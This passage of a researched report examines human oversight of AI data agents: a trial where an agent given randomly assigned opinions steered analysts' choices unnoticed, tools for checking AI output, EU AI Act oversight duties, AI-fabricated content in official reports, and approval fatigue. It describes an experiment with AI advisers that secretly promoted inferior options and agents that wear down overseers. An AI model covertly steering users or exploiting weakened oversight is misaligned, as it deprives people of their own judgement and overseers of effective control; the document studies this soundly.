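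KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, states that participants received the agent's opinion before expressing one of their own in 77% of decisions. The researchers suspect that many participants had no view at that point, and that the agent therefore supplied an opinion more often than it changed one.

In the 38 cases where a participant had already stated a preference, 60% switched sides when the agent disagreed and 6% did when it agreed (p < 0.001). One participant spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing an analysis plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the choices in the plan. The participant replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

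### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned to favour either expanding or ending the service, and its direct effect on participants' final recommendations was smaller and uncertain. When it favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended expanding the service, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The researchers estimated the difference at 17 points (p = 0.069), which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They also tested whether the agent could push people towards a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points but even less certain (p = 0.110).

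By the time participants reached the recommendation, they had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for argument. But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for the four earlier choices to predict whether participants who recommended one of the two main options would expand or end the service. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The analysis was not one of the registered tests and covers at most 50 people, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, it is plausible that the agent affected recommendations through the earlier choices, because those choices changed the estimate and the estimate largely determined the recommendation.

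A person who oversees only the last step may therefore miss earlier choices that affect the result. For example, a manager might have a human decide whether to expand or end the service. The human might decide carefully, but only after an agent had defined "productivity" and chosen which farms to include according to its own preferences.

### What the analysts remembered

After the task, participants had to explain each choice without looking back at the chat. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

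People who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who had resisted at least once. The first group averaged 71 and the second 73 on a scale from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (staking their professional reputation), 新智元 reports.

Participants who didn't mention the agent hadn't necessarily forgotten it. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a person who has accepted an argument can honestly give it as the reason without saying where it came from. Still, the answers show that even a good written justification doesn't establish who made the choice.

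Requarth describes a similar lack of awareness in an experiment where biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' attitudes on subjects such as the death penalty. Most of the writers did not notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference. Knowing about AI may not help either. In another study that Requarth cites, people with higher AI literacy who used ChatGPT on law school admission questions were more confident in their performance but worse at judging it. In the Anthropic trial, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

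### Deference is not always an error

Both options in the trial were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself an error of commission or evidence of automation bias. The trial measured deference, which is letting the AI's preference settle a choice, whether or not a correct answer exists. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance usually assumes a ground truth, which is needed to judge how much reliance is too much.

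Deference can be reasonable, since an analyst who sees no reason to prefer one of two measures loses little by taking a colleague's suggestion. The agent also helped in other ways. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI, and reviewers who didn't know who had used it found serious errors in six of their analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because the 11 chose to work alone, they may have differed from the others in skill or care, but such a large gap in errors makes it hard to argue that analysts should simply avoid agents.

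So the same tool may reduce errors and also make choices that the analyst would otherwise make. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would approve the results, since the code runs and each method is acceptable. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) worries about this kind of analysis, which looks sound but depends on judgement calls the analyst barely considered. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the alternatives would change the conclusion.

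The harm of deferring to AI is easier to see when one option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options, one designed to be the best, for ordinary financial or emotional decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some people then consulted an AI adviser that secretly aimed to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of their users called them helpful.

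That experiment had a right answer and a deceptive adviser, whereas Anthropic's trial had neither. An analyst may not be able to tell the difference from the conversation alone. Fifty people worked with an agent whose opinions were decided by coin flips, and none of them guessed that someone had assigned it a position.

### Persuaded or going along

Perhaps the participants were simply persuaded. The agent gave honest reasons, and professionals are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Persuasion would also explain why the participants repeated the agent's arguments afterwards.

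In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI was reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human reply speed and message length. A data agent has no such limits, and it can also offer to write the code for the option it recommends.

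People may also resist an AI less than they would a colleague. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They seem to have argued less because they thought an AI could not be persuaded. In Anthropic's trial that belief would have been partly wrong, since clear evidence could persuade the agent.

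Other details suggest that many participants simply deferred to the agent. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely volunteered why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. Both could be, since one person can accept the choice of measure on its merits and accept the choice of weights without checking it to save time.

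The distinction matters less than it seems to for the reader of the finished analysis. A participant whose coin had landed the other way would have heard an equally honest case for the opposite option and would probably have accepted it. Participants who were persuaded had heard a good argument for one option, but had not weighed it against the argument for the other. The trial had no group advised by human colleagues with randomly assigned opinions, so it can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

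### How far the trial's result extends

The agent had instructions to argue for a side, which most agents don't. All participants did the same task with artificial data, and they knew the methods but not farming. Specialists analysing data from their own field would more often start with a view, though the participants who had one switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Almost a third of participants had no more than two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which left more room for choices made after seeing data than registering it in advance would have. The late registration is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason for caution about the weaker results.

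The artificial instructions may matter less than they appear to, because ordinary agents also tend to choose certain options without them. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A default preference like this pushes everyone who uses the agent in the same direction, whereas the coin flips gave participants differing advice.

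Suppose two analysts work independently on four choices, each between two options they are equally likely to pick. The chance that they agree on all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If both instead use an agent with the same default preferences and follow it 86% of the time, the chance that they agree on any one choice is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, and the chance that they agree on all four is about 33%. Their matching results would look like independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus when many teams, including AI safety teams, use the same model.

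## Interfaces that help people check AI results

People skip checks that take too long, and even a careful checker can start to define the problem as the agent does. Software designers have responded by changing what appears on the screen and when. Some designs make checking quicker, for example by linking an answer to the source sentences it is based on. Others delay the answer so that people think about the problem first. A design works if it helps people catch more errors, but researchers have more often measured whether users feel confident or find the tool useful.

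### Links from an answer to its source

Journalists and their partners in California are building a database of police use of force from over 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. A language model can read a 35-page case file and return the name of an officer who used force, but a journalist may have to read all 35 pages to confirm it. An engineer on the project wrote a keyword search that made reviewing seven times faster, but it flagged many irrelevant passages and missed some relevant ones.

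The journalist could instead ask the model which sentences support its answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested this in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* by giving the model only those sentences and asking the question again. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 74% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. Newer models may do better.

Their program, BLIP, searches for a short passage that does lead back to the same answer. The passage has to meet this condition:

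**the model's answer from the passage alone = the model's answer from the full text**

The two answers can be worded differently as long as they mean the same thing. BLIP splits the text into 20 blocks and discards the unnecessary ones. It then removes sentences from the rest until removing any one more would change the answer. The final passages averaged 3% to 12% of the text, and finding one cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

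The journalist sees the officer's name next to a few sentences from the file and can notice when those sentences don't support the name. One passage in a user test read "Involved officer: reporting officer", followed by a name. Participants complained that they couldn't tell whether this officer had used force or only written the report. That doubt is useful because it gives the journalist a reason to open the file.

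BLIP guarantees only that the model gives the same answer from the passage alone, and that answer may be wrong. The search for a short passage also leaves out evidence against the answer. For example, page 4 of a file might name the wrong officer and page 30 might correct it. If the model overlooked the correction, it gives the same wrong name from page 4 alone, so BLIP shows page 4. BLIP can return several passages, but each has to support the same answer.

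Eight people compared BLIP's passages with those from an ordinary relevance search. They rated BLIP 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the search 3.1. They judged that BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many wrong answers the participants caught.

PaperTrail, a tool for researchers, shows some of what an AI's answer leaves out (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026, *PaperTrail*). It breaks both the answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. The user sees which claims in the answer have no support in the papers, and which claims in the papers are missing from the answer. The matching depends on extracting the claims correctly. In two tests, the program found 62% and 88% of the claims in a reference list, though the list used in the 62% test came from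 an older language model and contained mistakes.

Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and a version with ordinary source links for another. In each task they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI-written draft about four papers on Mars exploration. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.015), but they edited no more than with ordinary links. By a measure based on the number of words changed, they left 73% of the draft unchanged with ordinary links and 75% with PaperTrail.

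Users also rated PaperTrail as harder to use. One called it "cluttered" on a small laptop screen, where nested windows showed only a line or two of text at a time. More than half mentioned a lack of time, and several complained about slow responses. One participant wrote that they had "depended on the AI more" for that reason. The number of words changed is a crude measure, because correcting a false figure can change fewer words than rephrasing a true sentence. Still, people left the text as intact as before, so they probably did not act on their doubts.

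### Splitting an analysis into steps

A link to the source helps people check an answer taken from a text. In data analysis, the mistake is often in a step between the source and the answer, so other tools show the steps and let people change them.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two early examples of these interfaces in 2024. One went through the analysis a step at a time and listed the AI's assumptions next to its code. The other divided the whole analysis into assumptions, a plan and code, all of which the user could edit. In the analysis of the November returns, the user might have seen the assumption "count the units returned" and changed it to "count the products". In an experiment with 18 people, users said they felt more in control than with a chatbot and found it easier to correct and verify the work, but these opinions don't measure how many errors they found.

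WaitGPT, which Xie and colleagues built in the same year, draws the AI's code as a graph with a node for each operation. Users can inspect the data between operations and change an operation directly. An analyst with the furniture chain's data could have compared the tables before and after the step that deleted rows with blank dates and found half a million orders missing. After testing the tool with 12 people, Xie and colleagues concluded that it helped users detect errors.

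In *Assist, Don't Analyze*, Koonchanok, Kale and Reda (2025) kept the steps easy to inspect by giving the AI less to do. Their language model only matches a request to a list of permitted tasks and translates it into a statistical formula, and ordinary statistical software does the calculations. In their example, an airline analyst types that longer flights cost more, and the screen shows the formula "price ~ duration", a model that predicts price from duration. A reader can quickly check a formula this short against what the analyst typed.

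The program also plots the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted prices. They should look random, but here the model fits badly and the prices form two clusters. The analyst selects the clusters, discovers that one is economy class and the other business class, and adds class to the formula. The plot helps the analyst find an important variable missing from the model, but only because the data included a column for class and the analyst recognised what the clusters meant. Koonchanok and colleagues have not tested the tool with users.

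All these tools show the steps the AI took, but not the steps it should have taken and didn't, such as removing trial accounts. Long analyses are also hard to check, because nobody wants to inspect 200 steps. Newer tools therefore have a language model summarise the steps, but the summary can introduce mistakes. Elshehaly, Jianu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Collaboration*, gave GPT-4 hand-drawn diagrams of an analysis. It identified the questions, observations and hypotheses, but its structured record was incomplete. When they asked it to expand the example into a story, it added an observation that was not in the original diagram. This is harmless in a story, but it would be a false entry in a record of a real analysis.

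### Warnings about an agent's assumptions

The tool MUSE (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) combines summaries of a data agent's work with warnings. A slider sets the level of detail, from the title of each stage down to the raw code and output. While the agent works, a second AI system checks each finished stage against a list of common mistakes and puts a badge on anything suspicious.

In the designers' example, a sales manager is forecasting demand when a badge appears on one stage because the agent deleted every row with a missing value, which removed the early sales history of many products. The manager picks "Keep rows with partial history" from three suggested repairs, and MUSE passes the instruction to the agent. RADAR sends such conflicts back to the agent, whereas MUSE leaves the decision to a person.

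Chen and colleagues divided 15 people into three groups of five. Each person had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. The researchers counted a task as successful if the agent produced a working analysis in time and they found no mistakes in how it prepared the data or chose, trained and tested the model.

| | Raw logs | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
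|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | The agent's messages, code and output | Summaries in three layers, with warnings | Summaries in five levels, with the same kind of warnings |
| How they dealt with a problem | Found it themselves and wrote to the agent | Read the warning, then found and fixed the cause themselves | Asked for the reason and chose a suggested repair or check |
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
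| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings fixed, on average | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Both successful groups had summaries and warnings, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped them succeed. MUSE also added built-in repairs and checks, which led people to fix more warnings but did not raise the success rate.

The results for individual participants suggest that novices benefited from the assistance. With raw logs, the two people with technical expertise succeeded in all four of their tasks, while the three novices succeeded in one of six. In the other two groups, novices succeeded in 10 of 12. In all seven failures, participants ran out of time at the 30-minute limit. The assistance therefore seems to have helped novices reach a sound analysis in time, which differs from helping them notice that a finished analysis is wrong. Two people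 accounted for four of the five failures with raw logs, so different participants could have changed the result considerably.

The warnings that people ignored may matter more than those they acted on. The most common type, 56% of the total, concerned unverified assumptions about the data, such as what a column means. People rarely acted on these warnings, which called for judgement. They requested two revisions and asked one question, compared with seven requests for revision in response to warnings about method. A typical concern about method was that the agent had tested its predictions on only one portion of the data, so a good score could have been luck. A novice can request the standard remedy for that with a click, but to resolve a warning about a column, someone has to find out what the column means. Unverified assumptions of this kind often lead to errors of scope, which automatic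 checks also struggle to catch.

A badge can also lead to errors of omission, because a stage without one looks safe. Chen and colleagues developed their list of mistakes from 20 data science tasks and acknowledge that it won't cover every error. MUSE also lets users verify a result, for example by recalculating a score of how well a forecast fits. That catches an arithmetic mistake, but a forecast trained on the wrong rows would pass. The five people who had MUSE used this feature five times in ten tasks.

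### Views that stay on the screen

In a long conversation with an agent, charts scroll out of sight along with the assumptions behind them. Lee, Kuo and Ma (2026), in *Agentic Dashboards*, propose a screen that persists while the agent rearranges it. They define it by five properties:

- **Spec-based**: a designer writes a specification of what the analysis is for, and the agent decides how to carry it out.
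- **Compositional**: the agent assembles linked charts, so that a selection in one applies to the others.
- **Steerable**: the user directs the agent by selecting things on the charts as well as by typing.
- **Traceable**: each chart keeps a record of its data, method, assumptions and checks.
- **Adaptive**: the agent changes the charts as the questions change, but keeps earlier selections.

The specification also lists the actions that the agent must not take or needs approval for, and the checks that every result must pass. Lee and colleagues warn that an agent may misinterpret a written rule, so ordinary code may have to enforce the important ones. They also suggest that the agent ask about unclear requests and decline those outside its scope. The user might have to preview or approve any step that substantially changes the data or the method, and should be able to undo it.

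In one example, an expert asks how a city's air quality differed in July. An AI agent draws a daily trend, a map of the monitoring stations and a chart of air quality by wind direction, with July selected in all three. The expert then circles the stations along a highway and asks, "What is different here?" The agent enlarges the map, splits the trend into the selected stations and the rest, and adds a comparison of pollutants that highlights nitrogen dioxide. It proposes removing the wind chart, and the expert agrees.

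The expert can open the record behind the pollutant chart and see which stations and days it covers. This would show, for instance, if the chart still covered the whole year after the expert had selected July. The expert may also have been wrong to agree to remove a chart, though nobody in the example points this out. Wind carries traffic fumes towards some stations and away from others, so that chart could help explain the difference. Asking for approval doesn't prevent an error if the person sees no reason to refuse.

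The agentic dashboard is a proposal, and no user has tried one. Lee and colleagues concede that a traceable result can still be wrong. They also list ways the dashboard could look right when the analysis is flawed, such as a misunderstood question or a filter that isn't applied to every chart.

An agent that shares a display with a person also has to know what the display contains. Many charts on web pages are pictures with no data in the page's code, so an agent has to estimate values from the pixels. *VACP* (Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Visual Analytics Context Protocol, through which charting software gives the agent a structured description of the current charts, selections and settings, and a list of the actions currently available. The agent can request the exact data behind a chart or carry out an action, and it gets back a confirmation or an error message.

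Stähle and colleagues tested several models on 15 elementary tasks, such as finding a country on a bubble chart for a given year. Agents that worked from screenshots and the page's code succeeded in 28% to 73% of runs, depending on the model, while agents that used only the protocol succeeded in 97%. One agent without the protocol estimated weather patterns by counting coloured pixels. Newer models than those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, may need the protocol less for tasks this simple.

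The protocol prevents agents from misreading charts. It could also make checking easier, because the agent's selections appear on the person's display and developers can require a person to confirm risky actions. The experiment tested only the agents, so it doesn't show whether people notice more mistakes this way. Even with exact data, one GPT-5.2 agent missed an outlier because it applied only one statistical definition of "outlier".

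### Judging before seeing the answer

Most of these displays let people see the AI's result before they have formed their own view. A cognitive forcing function instead makes people think before they can accept the AI's advice. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in an experiment in which 199 people decided how to replace ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. One version asked people for their own decision before showing the AI's, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request.

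People with these versions accepted wrong advice less often than people who got the advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance the most. The approach also worked better, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it less than others do.

Later results are mixed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite experiments in which withholding the AI's direct answer made people rely on it less when it was wrong, but often slowed them down and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to rely on it. If people also reject more good advice, they follow less wrong advice but miss more that is right. Anthropic's trial showed that committing to a view is also weak protection against an agent that argues back.

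Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried a gentler version in *VArify*, showing the evidence before the answer. Their program answers questions about food and health using FoodAtlas, a database of relationships extracted automatically from more than 155,000 scientific papers. In a preliminary study, five students used an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. They started from the answer and then searched the tables for entries that matched it.

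VArify first shows a short summary of the evidence and a diagram that links foods to chemicals and chemicals to diseases. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box confirming that they have reviewed the evidence. They can also open the source sentence behind a link, correct the database search and run the question again.

Six food scientists tried the program. One wondered why it linked so few foods to heart disease and found that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Correcting the term brought up more evidence. The same person doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that the researchers in that study had injected the blueberries with it. Nobody had planted these errors, and a user might have missed both in an ordinary chat answer.

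The forced pause worked less well. One participant looked for answers in the diagram before ticking the box, but another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A person can also tick it without reading anything. A language model writes the summary, so people may anchor on the summary instead of on the answer. The study had no comparison group, and VArify's designers do not claim that the program reduces overreliance.

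### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Many experiments found that having an AI explain itself did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier than doing the task again. In their five experiments, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

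Checking whether a highlighted route through a large maze crosses a wall is much faster than solving the maze. On hard mazes, people given a highlighted route as an explanation accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people given only the answer. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because solving them took little effort. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and paying people more for correct answers reduced overreliance on the AI.

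The same reasoning applies to an analyst's time. A check is worth doing if

**the chance that it catches an error × the cost of letting the error through > the cost of the check**

If a check has a 5% chance of catching an error that would take ten hours to fix later, it saves 30 minutes on average. An analyst would be right to skip the check if it took 50 minutes of reading code, but should do it if a table of row counts cut that to two minutes. PaperTrail gave people more to look at and little time to look at it, which may be why their doubts didn't lead them to edit more.

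A language model usually explains its answer with more text written to support it, and checking that text can take as long as checking the answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Danry and colleagues found in 2025 that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Diagrams can have a similar effect. The VArify paper cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

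Showing users where to look for errors may help them more than giving a general justification. In one laboratory study cited by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, marking parts of an answer according to the model's confidence helped users catch errors. Such marking works only if the model is less confident where it is wrong, which is unlikely if it has misinterpreted the question.

### What neither the screen nor the analyst contains

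Even a quick check needs something to start from. VArify's designers describe the limits of checking with two questions, whether the information is on the display and whether the user already knows it:

| | On the display | Missing from the display |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows it | Can compare the two | Can notice the gap and look for the cause |
| The user doesn't know it | Can look up the source | Has nothing to prompt a search |

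The scientist who corrected the heart disease search had noticed that the list of foods was too short. A newcomer to food science, not knowing how many foods to expect, might have accepted it.

In the bottom right corner of the table, nobody notices a problem. Suppose the furniture chain also sells through a website whose orders are stored in a separate database. The agent never opens that database, and the analyst, an outside consultant, doesn't know the website exists. BLIP can't link to the database, a step-by-step display has no step for it, and the dashboard's records correctly list only the files the agent used.

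Overcoming this limit requires information from outside the analysis. The consultant could compare total sales with the company's published accounts, where the missing orders would show up as a discrepancy. An employee who reads the draft might also ask where the online orders are.

### Which designs help people find errors

The best evidence that these interfaces reduce mistakes comes from simple experiments with known right answers. Cognitive forcing reduced the acceptance of wrong advice about meals, explanations that were quick to check reduced it in maze tasks, and marking a model's confidence helped people catch errors in its text. None of these experiments involved a long analysis by a data agent. MUSE comes closest to that setting, and its results favour summaries and warnings over raw logs, at least for novices. They don't show that its built-in repairs and checks prevent more errors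 than plain warnings do. The evidence for WaitGPT is one small favourable test.

The evidence for BLIP and for Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tools is mainly that people liked them. PaperTrail made people more sceptical but didn't change how much they edited. One expert found two errors while using VArify, but it is not known whether they would have found them without it.

Counting errors is a better way to judge an interface than asking users how confident they are. In the MUSE experiment, average confidence in the results was 5.8 with MUSE, 4.2 with raw logs and 2.6 with plain summaries and warnings. Yet the group with plain summaries and warnings succeeded in nine of ten tasks, and the group with raw logs in only five. A company that chose the design its analysts preferred might also reject cognitive forcing, since people gave the most effective versions the lowest ratings.

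VArify's designers say the next step in their research is a controlled comparison with planted errors. The other designs need the same test. Researchers could give groups of analysts finished analyses, some containing a deleted year or a wrong definition of "active customer", and measure how many errors each group finds, how many sound results it rejects and how long it takes.

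## Rules, responsibility and the skills that oversight needs

Organisations that already use data agents can't wait for those tests to decide who checks an agent's work and who answers for it when it is wrong. The usual solution is human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people understand, question, correct or stop automated work. In practice, this often means one person reads the result and signs it.

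### What EU law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the provider (usually the company that develops the system) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also build in oversight measures, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both.

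The customer, called the deployer, has duties of its own. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles put their duties on organisations and not on the individual overseer, who must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
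- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants and an analyst reviews the scores. The analyst would need to know, for example, that the system does badly with self-employed people, and would need the authority to reject a score even if the sales team objects.

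The requirement about automation bias is the weakest, because people can know about a bias and still have it. In the autocomplete experiment described earlier, warning writers about biased suggestions made no difference. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective but specifies no way to measure this and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A bank could therefore train its analyst, provide a stop button and still not know whether the analyst ever notices a wrong score.

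The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate.

### Which analyses count as high-risk, and from when

Whether the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends more on the system's purpose than on its technology. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered by Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that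 ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. A data agent that explains a furniture chain's falling sales would therefore not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the chain used it to rank job applicants.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The EU published the final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nine days before the deadline. Its preamble gives two reasons for the delay, late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for Annex III as 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas.

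The same regulation softened a duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn enough about AI, where previously they had to ensure that staff had that knowledge.

### Invented references in a government report

Article 14 would probably not have covered either of two well-documented cases in which AI errors got past human review and into official work. Both cases happened outside the EU and involved people using general-purpose AI tools for what looked like routine office tasks.

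In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check a computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and official policy. The firm explained its use of AI in a letter included in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). DEWR had agreed to a tool based on ChatGPT for analysing the code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

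The final report cited books and articles that do not exist. According to emails and letters in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), an academic who studies welfare noticed the errors, and a journalist asked the department about them on 22 August 2025. One invented book appeared in the references on five pages. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, also found a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

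Deloitte told the Department of Finance that everyone on the team had learned to check AI output against source materials, and that staff had reviewed the output before using it. They corrected some errors and missed others. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". An invented reference can have a plausible author, publisher and page number, so reviewers have to look for the book itself to detect the error. Evidently, nobody did this for every reference.

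Deloitte had not told DEWR about the AI-written citations, so the department had less reason to check them. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department demanded the final instalment back, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract.

Deloitte then reviewed the whole report under its chief risk officer, corrected the references and the court summary, and stood by its findings. The department published the new version in October. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department replaced that version with a further corrected one in February 2026. The known AI errors are in the citations and the court summary, and none of these documents shows a mistake in the analysis of the code.

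### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa. The group relied mainly on advice from West Midlands Police. After public criticism it met again on 24 October to reconsider the decision, and the police gave it a written report.

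According to the report, Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023, but that match never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, traces the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

Cooke found that some of the material never went through the force's intelligence structure, which should have validated it. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, concludes that the force failed to do "even basic due diligence". The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that some of the force's claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam had also come from AI.

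Nobody later in the process caught the errors either. The advisory group asked the police for clearer reasons, but the MPs thought it should have challenged the answers, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The chief constable had not been told about Copilot when he told the committee on 6 January 2026 that the force did not use AI, and he had to correct this six days later.

An August update from the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), lists five people under investigation. They include a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and senior officers who allegedly failed to make sure the report was accurate. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

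AI was only part of the problem. The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the police wrote the report containing it afterwards, though a letter they sent six days before the ban did include some AI-derived claims. Other errors came from people. According to the report, 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the Maccabi supporters' part in the disorder. People are less likely to check a claim that fits what they already think, whether it comes from a colleague or from Copilot.

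Anyone could have checked the invented books against a library catalogue, and the invented match against a fixture list, and found the errors within minutes. An analyst reviewing a data agent's work has a harder job, because they can't look up which type of join is right. These cases are therefore good evidence that organisations skip easy checks, but they provide little evidence of how well people do difficult ones.

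### How agents may wear down their overseers

Difficult checks need skill. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that working with agents erodes that skill.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reviewing the final output misses some errors and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance. The supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the task finished but has to approve each step, check that it is right and foresee any harm. An agent can produce plans, reasoning and results faster than a person can read them, and it may ask for permission so often that the person stops paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

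The longer-term danger is that analysts lose skills they no longer practice. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because operators lose skill and awareness as a system does more by itself but still have to step in when it fails. An analyst who has not merged two tables by hand for a year may no longer think to check which rows a merge dropped.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals would favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later oversight worse. This is plausible, since people prefer chatbots that agree with them, but the researchers present it as a risk and have not observed the whole loop.

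One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but disagree with those who think these will solve the problem, because no display can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

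Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on research about aviation, medicine, essay writing and programming. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most research on oversight still concerns conventional AI. Mitchell and colleagues treat fatigue and loss of skill as parts of one process, though a night's rest can relieve fatigue but can't restore a lost skill.

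### What the evidence on skill shows

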